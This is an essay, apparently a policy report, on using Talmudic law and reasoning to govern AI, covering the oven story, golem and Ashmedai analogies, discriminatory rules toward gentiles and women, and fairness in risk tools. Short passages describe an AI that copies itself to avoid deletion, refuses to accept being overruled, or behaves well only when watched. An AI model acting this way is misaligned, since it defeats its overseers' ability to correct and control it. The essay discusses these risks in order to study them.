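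These answers suggest different rules for an AI adviser, though the comparison is only an illustration. Under the first, a committee would listen to AI but discount advice that one side got by asking a chatbot to support it. This is sensible because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Under the second, the committee could ask AI which of the committee's rules applied in a doubtful case, but the AI could not reverse a vote. Under Maimonides' position, AI would have no say in the decision.

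Samuel's use of the story resembles a *kal va-homer*: if rabbis may overrule God, people may surely overrule a machine. However, Rabbi Jeremiah justified overruling God by quoting God's own words to show that God had handed the law over to people. People's authority over AI doesn't come from AI, so they can refuse its advice without its permission, but they still need it to accept the refusal. God smiles at losing the argument, but a superintelligence that didn't accept being outvoted might go ahead anyway. People can therefore follow Rabbi Joshua's example only if alignment researchers have already built a system that lets people overrule it.

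An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post uses the rabbis' refusal in the story to argue that people should keep deliberating even if AI diagnoses cancer better than any radiologist and settles disputes more fairly than any judge. The argument is plausible for judges but not for radiologists. Whether a sliced oven counts as a vessel is a legal question that a court can settle by deciding it, whereas a vote among doctors can't change whether a tumour is harmful.

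The rabbis had a different rule for medicine. Yoma 83a discusses whether a sick person should eat on the Day of Atonement, when Jews fast. If the patient says he needs to eat, he eats, even if a hundred doctors disagree. If a doctor says he needs to eat and the patient denies it, people feed him anyway. The majority doesn't decide, because the aim is to avoid a death. By the same reasoning, a hospital might act on an AI system's warning even when most of its doctors think the patient is fine, at least if the extra treatment is safe.

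Medical decisions often involve values as well. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities uses Chang's idea of parity to discuss treatment decisions in which relieving suffering may conflict with prolonging life. Even if an AI system might give the best available estimate of a child's chances, the parents and doctors would still have to decide whether those chances justified more treatment. Similarly, a city should use the most accurate calculation of the load a bridge can carry, but its residents can decide whether they want a bridge.

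### Between the golem and God

In July 2026, a commentator who posts as Teortaxes objected more broadly that Judaism has no good model for advanced AI, because the golem is too small and the biblical God is too remote.

A golem is an artificial man in Jewish legend. The idea goes back to Sanhedrin 65b, where Rava makes a man, though the Talmud doesn't call him a golem. Jeremy Dauber, in Sapir (2023), traces the word to Psalm 139, where it refers to an unformed body. Just before the story, Rava says that righteous people could create a world if they wished, and that only their sins separate them from God. New Kabbalah's *How to Create a Golem* connects this statement to the story, saying that Rava's man couldn't speak because Rava, like everyone else, was not free of sin. After the story, the Talmud mentions two rabbis who studied the secrets of creation every Friday, made a calf and ate it.

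Rava's man simply obeys. The dangerous golem comes from later legends. In one that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, a golem grows every day until its maker can no longer reach the word on its forehead that keeps it alive. He orders it to take off his boots and rubs out the first letter when it bends down, but the golem turns to clay and crushes him to death. Aish's *AI and the Golem* compares the golem of legend to AI systems that copy themselves to avoid deletion, or whose priorities drift away from ours. The comparison suits a powerful machine that misunderstands its instructions. But Grimm's golem falls for a simple trick, so it is stronger than its maker but no cleverer, which lends some support to Teortaxes's point.

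David Zvi Kalman (2024), in *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, suggests that people should see themselves in God's position and AI as their child. He considers this much less dangerous than treating AI as a god. In the Bible, God makes creatures in his own image, gives them laws and watches them go wrong. Developers worry that AI will go wrong too, and they call this the alignment problem. Kalman writes that Jews call it "all of history". People kept struggling to do right long after Sinai, so he thinks developers should feel trepidation about relying on any code of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* makes a joke of the same idea. In it, God defends his latest humans, while Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, calls "human alignment" a publicity stunt.

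Kalman's comparison makes God seem less remote, but it also changes the meaning of the oven story, which his essay doesn't discuss. The rabbis become the AI, and God becomes its maker. He tells them what his law means, and they answer that he has already issued the text and its interpretation is up to them. For Samuel, that reply is a defence of human freedom. If an AI model gave the same reply about its constitution, its developers would call it a serious alignment failure. They might also be less able to respond than God, who could send a flood, because a superintelligence could be more powerful than its makers.

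Other Jewish sources discuss beings that are superior to people but not divine. In 1965 Norman Lamm, an Orthodox rabbi who later became president of Yeshiva University, wrote an essay on what intelligent alien life would mean for humanity's place in the universe. Hollander applies Lamm's ideas to AI in *Rabbi Lamm, Aliens, and Imitating God in the Age of AI*. Aliens are closer in scale than a golem to what Teortaxes has in mind, but Lamm was asking about human significance, and a government also has to ask about control. Hollander (2026) similarly argues in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* that Jewish discussion of AI dwells on philosophy when it should consider how to protect humanity.

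The Talmud has a story about controlling a more capable being, which this report applies to AI only as an illustration. In Gittin 68a–b, King Solomon needs help to build the Temple. His officer captures Ashmedai, the king of the demons, with a chain engraved with God's name, and Solomon holds him until the Temple is finished. When they are alone, Solomon asks what makes demons superior to people. Ashmedai offers to show him if Solomon takes off the chain and hands over his ring. Solomon agrees, and Ashmedai throws him about a thousand miles and takes his throne.

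Solomon wanders from door to door telling people that he used to be king. The rabbis begin to wonder whether he is telling the truth, because a madman wouldn't stick to one delusion. They find out that the reigning king no longer sends for his chief officer and never takes off his socks in front of his wives (demons have birdlike feet). So they give Solomon another ring and another chain, and Ashmedai flees at the sight of him. Solomon lost control because he wanted to know something that only Ashmedai could show him. The rabbis regained it by comparing what different people had noticed, but they also needed a second chain that still worked, which the developers of a superintelligence couldn't count on having.

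## Is the moral content of the texts fit for present use?

A person can admire how the rabbis argued and still refuse to take moral advice from them. The tractate with the rulings on oxen and fires also gives Jews and gentiles different rights. Other tractates accept slavery, bar women from most testimony and prescribe death for working on the Sabbath. AI systems serve people of every religion and none, so anyone who wants these texts to help govern AI has to address such rules.

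### The rules behind the objection

The ordinary law of the goring ox applies only when both owners are Jews. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 3*, a Jew whose ox gores a gentile's ox pays nothing, while a gentile whose ox gores a Jew's ox pays in full, even if his ox has never gored before. A passage of the Jerusalem Talmud, quoted in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Amon and Moav and the Story of the Roman Officers (Part I)*, also requires a gentile to pay another gentile in full.

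| Owner of the goring ox | Owner of the dead ox | Payment if the ox has no record | Payment if it is forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jew | Jew | 200 | 400 |
| Jew | Gentile | 0 | 0 |
| Gentile | Jew | 400 | 400 |
| Gentile | Gentile | 400 | 400 |

The rabbis based the exemption on the word "neighbour" in Exodus 21:35, which they took to mean a fellow Jew. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 38*, they object that if "neighbour" excludes gentiles, a gentile owner should also be exempt, and if it includes them, a Jewish owner should pay. Rabbi Abbahu answers with a verse from Habakkuk, which he takes to mean that God saw the nations break the seven commandments he gave to all humanity, including bans on murder and robbery, and so released their property to Israel. This answer penalises an honest gentile for what other gentiles did.

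Maimonides gave a more practical explanation. He wrote that gentile courts don't make owners pay for what their animals do, so Jewish courts apply the same rule to gentile victims. He explained the full payment required of gentile owners as a fine to make them careful. His account of gentile courts fits the Islamic law around him, which often excused the owner, better than Roman law, under which an owner generally had to pay or hand over the animal. PaleoJudaica's *Ethnocentric law in Talmud* (2016) correctly calls the rule heavily biased and adds that ethnocentrism was normal in antiquity, but this doesn't help someone decide whether to follow the rule today.

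Other rules are at least as troubling:

- **Slavery.** In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 5*, if an ox kills a non-Jewish slave, its owner pays the slave's master a fixed thirty *sela*, whatever the slave was worth. In Gittin 38b, Shmuel says that a master who frees such a slave breaks a commandment. (The same passage tells how Rabbi Eliezer freed his slave to complete the ten men needed for prayer.)
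- **Women's testimony.** In Shevuot 30a, the rabbis infer from a verse about "two men" that women can't be witnesses in most cases.
- **Religious offences.** Mishnah Sanhedrin 7:4 prescribes stoning for blasphemy, idolatry, Sabbath-breaking and sex between men.
- **Heretics.** According to a tradition in Avodah Zarah 26b, people should neither push a gentile into a pit nor pull him out, but they should push in heretics and informers.

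Even one of the most admired sentences in the Mishnah has a version that covers only Jews. In Sanhedrin 4:5, the judges tell the witnesses that whoever saves a single life has saved a whole world. *Human Rights and Membership Rights in the Jewish Tradition* (Halbertal, 2007) quotes this wording, but the standard printed editions have "a single life of Israel". The universal version is probably the original, because important early manuscripts lack the words "of Israel" and the passage's argument makes more sense without them. It begins with Adam, who wasn't an Israelite, and says God created only one man so that nobody could boast of having a greater father. But generations of Jews studied the narrower version, and a company that put the sentence in a model constitution would be choosing between the two on moral as well as historical grounds.

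### Why quotations need care

People have been quoting such passages to harm Jews for about eight hundred years. In the 1230s Nicholas Donin, a convert from Judaism to Christianity, sent Pope Gregory IX a list of charges against the Talmud, some of them about its laws on gentiles. The French court put the book on trial in Paris in 1240. Rabbi Yehiel of Paris replied that those laws concerned ancient idolaters and not Christians, but the court condemned the Talmud. Officials burned some two dozen cartloads of manuscripts, probably in 1242. Hostile collections of extracts have appeared ever since. Lists on social media still include lines attributed to "Libbre David", a book that doesn't exist.

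Many of the quotations are real, so exposing the forgeries doesn't answer the objection. In *Learning From a Gored Ox* (2001), Ismar Schorsch, then chancellor of the Jewish Theological Seminary, says he has no intention of denying the evidence of a double standard. A fair critic gives the rule, explains where it stands in the discussion, and says what later happened to it. Defenders have the same duty, so someone who quotes the sentence about saving a life should mention the words "of Israel".

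### Laws that the rabbis made almost unusable

Under Deuteronomy 21, parents must bring a stubborn, gluttonous son to the elders, and the men of the town must stone him. The rabbis confined this law to about three months after puberty and to a boy who consumes set amounts of meat and wine. Rabbi Judah adds that his parents must be alike in voice, appearance and height, because in the verse they say "our voice". Sanhedrin 71a contains a tradition that no such son has ever existed or ever will, and that the law exists for people to study. The rabbis attribute this tradition either to Rabbi Judah, whose conditions hardly any parents could meet, or to Rabbi Simeon, who asks whether parents would have a boy stoned for eating a portion of meat and drinking some wine.

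Rabbi Simeon, a second-century rabbi, raises a moral objection with his question. But in Sanhedrin 72a, Rabbi Yose the Galilean asks much the same question and then defends the law. He says the Torah foresaw that the boy would use up his father's money and become a robber, so it is better for him to die before he is guilty. Applied to risk-scoring tools like COMPAS, his argument would support punishing people for predicted crimes. Rabbi Jonathan also says that he once saw a rebellious son and sat on his grave.

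The rabbis also disagreed about executions in general. In Mishnah Makkot 1:10, they call a court destructive if it executes one person in seven years, or, according to Rabbi Eleazar ben Azariah, one in seventy. Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva say that if they had sat on the court, no one would ever have been executed. According to the Talmud, they would have done this by asking the witnesses whether the victim might already have had a fatal defect, perhaps at the spot where the sword went in. Rabban Simeon ben Gamaliel answers that such judges would have increased the number of murderers.

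Korn, in *Jewish Ethics*, argues that the sanctity of human life led the rabbis to effectively rule out execution, and cites Sanhedrin 81b. But under a rule on the same page, a court may lock up a killer it can't formally convict and feed him a diet that kills him. Renouncing executions was also easier after Jewish courts had lost the power to carry them out. Some Jewish courts in medieval Spain regained that power and used it against informers.

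Korn also credits the rabbis with cancelling the biblical command to destroy the Canaanites and the people of Amalek, on the grounds that the Assyrian king Sennacherib had mixed up the nations and nobody could identify their descendants. But the passage he cites, Mishnah Yadayim 4:4, is about an Ammonite convert who wanted to join the community. Maimonides later wrote that the Canaanite nations had disappeared, but he didn't say so of Amalek. He did hold that Israel must offer peace to both the Canaanites and Amalek before going to war, on condition that they accept the seven commandments.

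In the twentieth century, Karelitz ruled that the law about pushing heretics into pits no longer applied, though his ruling doesn't condemn the law itself. He wrote that it belonged to a time when God's presence was obvious to everyone, and that in his own day it would look like violence and drive people further away. He told believers to draw heretics back with love.

### Equal treatment for gentiles

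In a story found in both Talmuds, two Roman officers study with the rabbis and praise the Torah, but object to its unequal treatment of gentiles. Posen Library's *Roman Officers Learn Torah* calls the story "a fanciful tale". In the Jerusalem version, Rabban Gamaliel responds by forbidding Jews to use property stolen from gentiles, because the practice disgraces God's name, but he doesn't change the law of the ox.

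Schorsch admires the rabbis for ending the discussion with a criticism of themselves. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Amon and Moav and the Story of the Roman Officers (Part II)* points out that in the Babylonian version the officers complain more about inconsistency than injustice, and that nobody in the passage disagrees with the law. This second reading is more accurate about the law itself, because the rabbis preserved a good objection but did not act on it.

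Other stories go further. In one that Halbertal quotes from the Jerusalem Talmud, students of Simeon ben Shetah buy him a donkey from a desert nomad and find a pearl hanging from it. They tell him the law lets him keep a gentile's lost property. He asks whether they think he is a barbarian, and makes them return the pearl. He also wants the nomad to bless the God of the Jews, so he cares about his religion's reputation as well as fairness.

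The rabbis also enacted rules "for the sake of the ways of peace". One requires a town with a mixed population to support poor gentiles along with poor Jews, bury their dead and comfort their mourners. Halbertal regards the ways of peace as a higher principle that corrects the law. A sceptic could call it prudence, since Jews needed to get on with their neighbours.

Menachem ha-Meiri, who wrote in Provence in the late thirteenth century, turned such exceptions into a general rule. He held that the unequal laws applied only to ancient nations without religion or moral discipline. In his view, anyone "disciplined through the ways of religion", including Christians and Muslims, has the same rights as a Jew in matters of lost property, mistakes in business and damage. He wrote of the goring ox that "we do not accord ourselves favourable treatment". Under his rule, every row of the table would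 read 200 and 400 for such people.

His rule still has a condition. In a comment translated by Yeshivat Har Etzion, Meiri forbids stealing from anyone, but doesn't require Jews to return the lost property of a person who has no religion. Whether this exception covers a modern atheist depends on what Meiri meant by religion. Halbertal thinks he meant belief in a creator who watches people and holds them to account. Abraham (2007) argues in *Is There an 'Enlightened' Idolatry?* that Meiri was judging conduct. Meiri continued to restrict the use of Christian ritual objects, so he probably still considered Christianity a form of idolatry, but one whose followers behaved decently. Abraham Isaac Kook, a chief rabbi in Palestine under British rule, read Meiri similarly in a letter reproduced in Sefaria's *Jews & Gentiles*. A law-abiding atheist has equal rights on this reading, but it isn't clear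 that he does on Halbertal's.

Meiri also had less influence than people who quote him may suppose. Mirsky (2021), in *How a Lover of Wisdom Returns*, says that Meiri's long-lost commentaries began to reappear only in the 1790s. Other medieval rabbis had relaxed the rules one at a time. The Tosafot, for example, let Jews sell cattle to gentiles because Jews in small communities had nobody else to sell to.

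Some Orthodox rabbis today reject Meiri's view altogether. Ben Johanan (2021), in *Uncensored*, cites several who say he wrote it to satisfy Christian censors, and one who trusts him because his manuscripts lay hidden for centuries where no censor could alter them. The history of the manuscripts shows that the text is authentic, though not that Meiri was sincere. But he repeated his principle dozens of times in a commentary for Jewish readers, more often than he needed to placate a censor.

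Modern rulings on medical care show why the reasons behind a ruling matter. The Talmudic permission to break the Sabbath to save a life originally covered only Jews. Observant Jewish doctors now treat everyone on the Sabbath, but rabbis justify this differently. Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, permitted it because refusing risked provoking hostility. Isser Yehuda Unterman, an Israeli chief rabbi, argued that the principle of "the ways of peace" expresses the Torah's own morality and is not a tactic.

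Patients receive the same treatment under either ruling, but Feinstein's reason would no longer apply if Jews had nothing to fear from their neighbours. Halbertal also worries that rules made by a persecuted minority become dangerous when that minority gains a state. AI developers face a similar problem. A model that treats people well only because it would be caught if it didn't may behave differently once nobody can stop it.

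### Where unequal rules remain

Divorce is the clearest case of a discriminatory rule that still does harm. A Jewish marriage ends when the husband willingly gives his wife a bill of divorce. A medieval ban attributed to Rabbenu Gershom required the wife's consent as well, but it didn't make the two equal. A wife whose husband refuses can't remarry, and any child she has with another man is a *mamzer*. A husband whose wife refuses can sometimes get permission from a hundred rabbis to remarry, and his children with an unmarried woman don't have that status.

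Rabbinical courts control Jewish divorce in Israel, so the rule binds secular couples too. Since 1995 the courts have been able to take away a refusing husband's driving licence or send him to prison. Many American Orthodox rabbis ask couples to sign a prenuptial agreement under which the husband owes his wife money for every day they live apart without a divorce. These measures free many women by putting pressure on their husbands, but some husbands hold out for years.

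Orthodox weddings still require male witnesses, while the Conservative movement's law committee has approved women as witnesses. Abraham uses this dispute to explain what an argument for change has to prove. An advocate of change can easily show that women today are educated and take part in public life, but must also show that the rabbis excluded women because they lacked education or experience, and the sources don't make the reason clear.

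He compares the problem to that of a group that has walked through a desert for generations in light clothes and now reaches colder country. Some keep the light clothes because their ancestors wore them. Others put on coats because they think their ancestors dressed for the weather. Both believe they are following tradition, and the weather alone doesn't determine which is right.

### Did the moral standard come from inside the tradition?

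If later rabbis corrected the texts, they needed a standard for deciding what to correct. Aharon Lichtenstein, an Orthodox rabbi who headed Yeshivat Har Etzion, raised the underlying question in a 1975 essay, "Does Jewish Tradition Recognize an Ethic Independent of Halakha?" His answer depends on what halakha means. If it means only the fixed rules, he considers the belief that a code can resolve every moral dilemma "patently false" (extract in Sefaria's *Halakha and Morality*). If it also includes the duty to go beyond the letter of the law, he considers ethics part of it. Jewish Philosophy Place's *Ethics Independent of Halakhah?* (2016) sums up his position as a qualified yes.

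Bava Metzia 83a has an example of this duty. Some porters break a rabbi's cask of wine, and he seizes their cloaks. Rav tells him to give them back. The rabbi asks whether that is the law, and Rav says yes and quotes Proverbs on walking in the way of good people. The porters then complain that they are poor and hungry after working all day, and Rav tells the rabbi to pay their wages too.

Philosophers draw opposite conclusions from Lichtenstein's essay. Statman (2012), in *Statmans opening comments*, points out that Lichtenstein accepts a natural morality whose force doesn't depend on revelation, and argues that this amounts to an independent ethic. Mittleman (2012), in *Mittleman Opening Comments*, asks how ethics can be separate from halakha if halakha commands people to do more than the rules require.

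Whichever is right, a duty to do more than the law requires solves only some of the problems. It could lead a Jewish owner to pay for a gentile's dead ox, but it wouldn't give the gentile a claim in court. And no one's generosity except her husband's can free a woman who is waiting for a divorce. Those cases need a change in the law or a new interpretation of it.

There is also evidence of outside influence. The Torah says "an eye for an eye", but the rabbis required payment instead. Korn attributes this change to their reasoning about justice, since one person's eye may not be worth the same as another's. Pomeranz, who compared the Mishnah's law of injury with Roman law, concludes that it was influenced by Roman statutes, which had replaced retaliation with payment centuries earlier. Both explanations could be true, because people often adopt a neighbour's rule and then find their own reasons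 for it. Schorsch likewise attributes the improved treatment of gentiles to changed circumstances, outside criticism and a stronger sense of justice.

Halbertal is right that the discomfort didn't begin with modern liberalism, since Simeon ben Shetah's pearl and Rabbi Simeon's question about the rebellious son long predate it. But other rabbis in the same books disagreed with them, and Halbertal concedes that interpretation can't be separated from "the values and moral sensibilities of the interpreter". A policymaker who follows Meiri rather than Rabbi Abbahu is relying on a moral judgment that can't come from Meiri's text alone, though the text can support it.

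### Other old laws with the same problem

Lawyers everywhere work with sources like this. The Roman jurists whose ideas about contract still shape European law treated slaves as property. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century writer on English law, held that marriage suspended a woman's separate legal existence. The US Constitution originally counted an enslaved person as three fifths of a free one when allocating seats in Congress. Some writers on AI borrow from the law of slavery. Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, has proposed giving robots a fund to pay for the harm they do, and nobody takes this as a defence of slavery, although the fund is modelled on the money that Roman masters let their slaves manage.

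Most modern legal systems can repeal a bad rule. Since the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, no American judge has been able to restore it by reinterpreting the older text. Rabbis who accept the Torah as God's word can't repeal a verse, so they limit it or find that the conditions for applying it no longer exist. The old rule remains in the text, and students still read it. Halbertal reports that some on Israel's extreme right still cite such passages to justify discrimination against non-Jews.

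A developer who trained a model on the Talmud to teach it case reasoning would also be training it on the law of the gentile's ox. Adding Meiri's commentary and the modern responsa would help, but the developer would still have to tell the model which of the texts to follow.

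## Can the method be used without the beliefs behind it?

Hoze advises studying the methods of Jewish law and leaving the theology aside. A secular committee that did so could simply drop the unequal laws about gentiles, which a rabbi has to reinterpret. But Hoze's explanation of why he thinks the system works is theological. He writes that its values are "derived from revelation" rather than from consensus or a social contract, which keeps the foundations fixed while their applications change. He adds that people can recognise this result without accepting the religious claim. That may be true, but to reproduce the result, someone who doesn't believe that the foundations came from God needs another reason to treat them as non-negotiable.

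### What American law professors borrowed

American legal scholars had tried something similar. In 1983 Robert Cover, a professor at Yale, published "Nomos and Narrative" in the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that the state is only one source of law, and that communities such as the Amish also make law by living according to texts, stories and duties they accept. He took part of his theory from Joseph Karo, who had distinguished what it takes to create a world from what it takes to keep one going.

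Other scholars followed Cover. In *In Pursuit of the Counter-Text* (1993), Suzanne Last Stone, a law professor at Cardozo, explains that they were attracted to Jewish law because it seemed to rest on people's commitment instead of a state's power, and it stayed coherent while people interpreted and practised it differently. Stone went back to the Jewish sources and concluded that these modern-looking features depended on religion. The rabbi who interprets the law and the Jew who obeys it both answer to God, and this affects how each behaves. In her view, no secular theory of justice could readily do for American law what God does for Jewish law.

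The disputes between the schools of Hillel and Shammai illustrate her point. The heavenly voice ruled against Shammai's school but called its opinions the words of the living God. A secular court can treat the losing side with respect, but it can't console that side by calling its opinions the words of God.

Stone also argues that the role of the divine lets Jewish law express both an ideal and a political order. In capital trials, for example, the rabbis had rules on voting and also required witnesses to have warned the killer just before the crime, so a court following the rules could hardly ever convict. Nissim of Gerona explained that the court's job was to judge by God's standard, while the king could punish murderers to keep order. An AI company that copied the court's caution would also need someone with the king's power to act quickly in an emergency.

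Hoze treats the age of Jewish law as evidence that it works. Kalman credits its survival to generations of leaders who worked hard to keep it relevant, rather than to the perfection of its starting principles. Most of those leaders believed that God required this work of them. The staff of a standards agency may be just as conscientious, but their obligation to do the work ends if they change jobs.

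Still, secular law can put a principle beyond ordinary politics. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. Its drafters had lived through Nazi rule and didn't need revelation to see why this mattered. Germans could replace the whole constitution, but religious communities can also abandon their laws, as many Jews have. So Hoze's fixed foundations don't strictly require God. Belief also has a drawback, if Yudkowsky is right that it protects premises from serious doubt.

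### Woodchoppers and respirators

Case reasoning looks easier to detach from religion, since secular judges use it every day. In his 1990 article "Woodchoppers and Respirators", Louis Newman, a scholar of Jewish ethics, examined how it works with very old cases. Washofsky sets out Newman's argument and replies to it in *The Woodchopper Revisited*.

The article concerns a note by Moses Isserles in the *Shulchan Aruch* about a *goses*, a person who will probably die within three days. Nobody may hasten the death, even by pulling away a pillow whose feathers, some people believed, kept the dying alive. But if the sound of a woodcutter near the house or salt on the patient's tongue is preventing the soul from leaving, people may remove it, because Isserles says this only takes away an impediment. According to an American Reform responsum from CCAR, the idea was that the rhythm of the chopping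 or the sharp taste held the patient's attention and kept him from relaxing into death.

Many Jewish ethicists have used this note as a precedent for switching off a respirator. Newman objected that Isserles was writing about someone on the point of death, while a terminally ill patient may have months to live. He also pointed out that nobody thought of woodchopping as medicine, so it isn't clear what a ruling about it implies for medical treatment. Anyone who applies the ruling to respirators has added an assumption of their own. Newman concluded that such readings are ["as much our work as theirs"](Washofsky quotes the line).

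Isserles's own examples are hard to reconcile. Taking salt off a patient's tongue means touching him, just as moving his pillow does. According to the CCAR's 1994 responsum *On the Treatment of the Terminally Ill*, some authorities decided Isserles was wrong about the salt, and others thought the contact too slight to matter. Joshua Boaz, a sixteenth-century commentator, said nobody should have put the salt there, because it couldn't heal the patient and only delayed his death. Modern authorities then had to decide how to classify the salt.

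| What the salt represents | Who reads it this way | What follows for a respirator |
|---|---|---|
| A charm that has nothing to do with medicine | Authorities who reject the comparison | Nothing |
| An outside force that can't restore the patient's own power to live | Waldenberg | Doctors may disconnect it once it does no more than this |
| Something that needlessly prolongs a dying person's suffering | Jakobovits | Doctors may withdraw it at the very end |
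| A treatment that no longer has any medical use | CCAR | Doctors may disconnect it when no hope of recovery remains |

The last three readings all allow doctors to switch off some respirators, but they could lead to different decisions in other cases. If a dying patient is unconscious and feels no pain, Waldenberg's reason still applies, but Jakobovits's may not.

David Ellenson, a Reform rabbi and scholar, called this kind of case reasoning "halakhic formalism". According to Knobel in *Death and euthanasia in Jewish law*, Ellenson thought it had the same features as any legal process. But Mehlman and Morrison (2015) point out in *The Death with Dignity Ballot Initiative* that rabbis who share the texts and the method can still reach opposing conclusions. Ellenson contrasted formalism with the "covenantal ethics" of Irving Greenberg, an Orthodox rabbi who saw people as God's partners and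 gave individuals much more say in such decisions. So the choice of method also depends on what a person believes about God.

Newman, in *The Challenges of New Reproductive Technologies for Jewish Ethics* (1992), explains that a rabbi cannot choose whatever reading he likes because he is trying to find one that fits the Jewish tradition as he understands it. Newman borrows a comparison from Ronald Dworkin, who likened judges to novelists writing a book together, one chapter each. Each writer has some freedom but must continue the story so far. An AI regulator that uses the Talmud has no duty to continue the Jewish tradition, so it can take lines from anywhere in the text. It does have such a duty towards its own statutes and earlier decisions, so it would do better to practise case reasoning on those.

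Reform Judaism shows what can happen when people keep the texts but no longer regard them as binding. Cohen (2005), in *Toward a Methodology of Reform Jewish Bioethics*, quotes the movement's description of its responsa as "guidance, not governance". Cohen, a Reform rabbi, says most Reform Jews make few of their life's decisions by halakha. Guidance of this kind may be enough for a committee that wants advice, but less so for one that hopes to restrain a company in a hurry to release a product.

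### Why borrowing can still work

Washofsky accepts that the woodchopper comparison depends on an assumption, as he says every analogy does. He argues that a comparison can persuade people who share its assumption, even though nobody can prove it. Readers who think the Torah wants to spare the dying needless suffering will find Jakobovits convincing, and those who don't will side with Yaakov Levy, a doctor who rejected Jakobovits's argument.

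Newman largely agrees that secular law has the same difficulty. His example is the Baby M case of the 1980s, in which New Jersey's courts had to decide whether a dispute over a surrogate mother's child belonged under contract law or family law. Both areas had precedents, but the courts couldn't use those precedents to decide which area applied.

Lawyers have also borrowed across religions for centuries. Christian universities in medieval Europe taught law from the writings of Roman jurists, most of whom were pagans. *Emerging Applications of Jewish Law in American Legal Scholarship* reports that American law schools now teach Jewish law and that several have institutes for it. Stone herself helped introduce a 2004 conference based on the assumption that legal and religious traditions "share a common interpretive structure" (Seligman and Stone, *Text, Tradition, and Reason in Comparative Perspective*).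 She criticized Cover's followers for leaving out what made the Jewish model work, which is not a reason to stop comparing the traditions.

Casuistry, the case reasoning used by Catholic moral theologians, is a close precedent for what Hoze wants. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin describe their work with an American commission on medical research in the 1970s. Its members had very different religious and philosophical views, yet they usually agreed about particular cases, such as which experiments on children were acceptable. They disagreed much more when they explained why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements", and Washofsky cites him in defence of analogy.

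People can use case reasoning without sharing a religion, as long as they already agree about enough cases. The commission's members could compare a proposed experiment with ones they all considered wrong. People who work on AI have fewer agreed cases to start from. Most would condemn a company that hid a failed safety test, but they disagree about whether a company should publish the weights of a powerful model.

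### The fairness problem as a test

Hoze says that Jewish priority rules can settle which kind of fairness should govern a tool that predicts reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that makes a choice necessary:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who will reoffend.
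- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags.

The equation comes from counting. If a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, and a group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.5, the tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who won't reoffend, or 40%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 people who won't reoffend, or about 17%.

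In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, the recidivism rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. The table uses the base rates from the worked example to show where the inequality can appear.

| Measure that differs | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 | Measures that stay equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% | PPV 60%, FNR 40% |
| False-negative rate | 74% | 40% | PPV 60%, FPR 17% |
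| Positive predictive value | 78% | 60% | FPR 17%, FNR 40% |

(The last row would require a more accurate tool for the first group.)

The arithmetic gives no reason to choose one row over another. Hoze chooses on the principle that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. This principle is a moral ranking, so it belongs to the content of Jewish law and not to its method. It also appears outside Jewish law. The Roman emperor Trajan wrote that it was better to leave a guilty person's crime unpunished than to condemn an innocent one, and William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Maimonides put the number at a thousand.

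Other rules on Hoze's list could support the opposite conclusion. Saving life comes before almost everything, which is a reason to flag more people, because a violent offender whom the tool misses may kill someone. The rule that active wrongs are worse than passive ones favours flagging fewer, because imprisoning someone is an act. Hoze also lists a rule that frequent duties precede infrequent ones, but rabbis use it mainly to decide what to do first, for example which of two blessings to say. Someone still has to decide which rule governs the case.

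People who agree on which mistake is worse still need to know how much worse it is. Suppose flagged people are sent to prison, and wrongly imprisoning a harmless person is *k* times as bad as missing a reoffender. To minimize expected harm, a court should imprison only people whose chance of reoffending is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). Blackstone's ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of 91%, and Maimonides' ratio of a thousand to one gives 99.9%. But Chouldechova cites estimates for risk tools in which missing a reoffender is the worse mistake, by a factor of 2.6 to more than 15. Those estimates would lower the threshold to between 28% and 6%.

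A flag from the tool in the example means a 60% chance of reoffending. Blackstone's ratio would forbid prison on that evidence, and the cost estimates would allow it. Both calculations use the same method, so the difference comes entirely from the values that people put into it. (Blackstone and Maimonides were writing about convictions for past crimes, and a prediction is weaker grounds for punishment. Some courts, on the other hand, use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and then a wrong flag may do little harm.)

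Hoze is right that regulators should state their ranking openly instead of leaving it to companies. A legislature can do that without consulting the Talmud, though a Jewish legislator might well find a ranking there.

### Telling guidance from decoration

In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the US Supreme Court required police to warn suspects of their right to remain silent. A footnote in the decision quotes Maimonides, who wrote that nobody may be declared guilty on his own admission. His rule is much stricter than the Court's, since it excludes even a free and truthful confession. One traditional explanation, which CCAR repeats, is that a person's life belongs to God, so he can't give it up by confessing. The justices still allowed voluntary confessions, and they based their ruling on the Fifth Amendment, so it would have been the same without the footnote.

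A reader can test whether a quotation matters to any policy paper by removing it and checking whether the recommendation changes. The Talmud's distinction between a glowing coal and a lit torch passes this test because it gives a reason to treat two kinds of model release differently. Hoze's argument relies on the principle about convicting the innocent, but quoting Blackstone would support the argument equally well.

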